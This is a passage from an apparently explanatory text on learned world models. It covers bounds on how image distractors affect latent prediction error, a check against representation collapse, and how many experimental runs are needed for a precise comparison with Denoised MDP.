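where ẑₖ and z̃ₖ are the two predicted latent states after k steps. They prove that altering the images can't change the model's prediction error, measured in the same way, by more than this amount. A model that gave every image the same code would score a perfect zero, so they also check that different states remain apart. For the delivery robot, changing the advertisement should leave the predictions almost the same, while changing the traffic light from green to red should not.

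The precision of the comparison also depends on the number of runs. If scores varied between runs as much as Denoised MDP's did with video, five runs per version would give a standard error of about 75 points for the difference between two versions. Reducing the standard error to 25 points would take about 45 runs of each.
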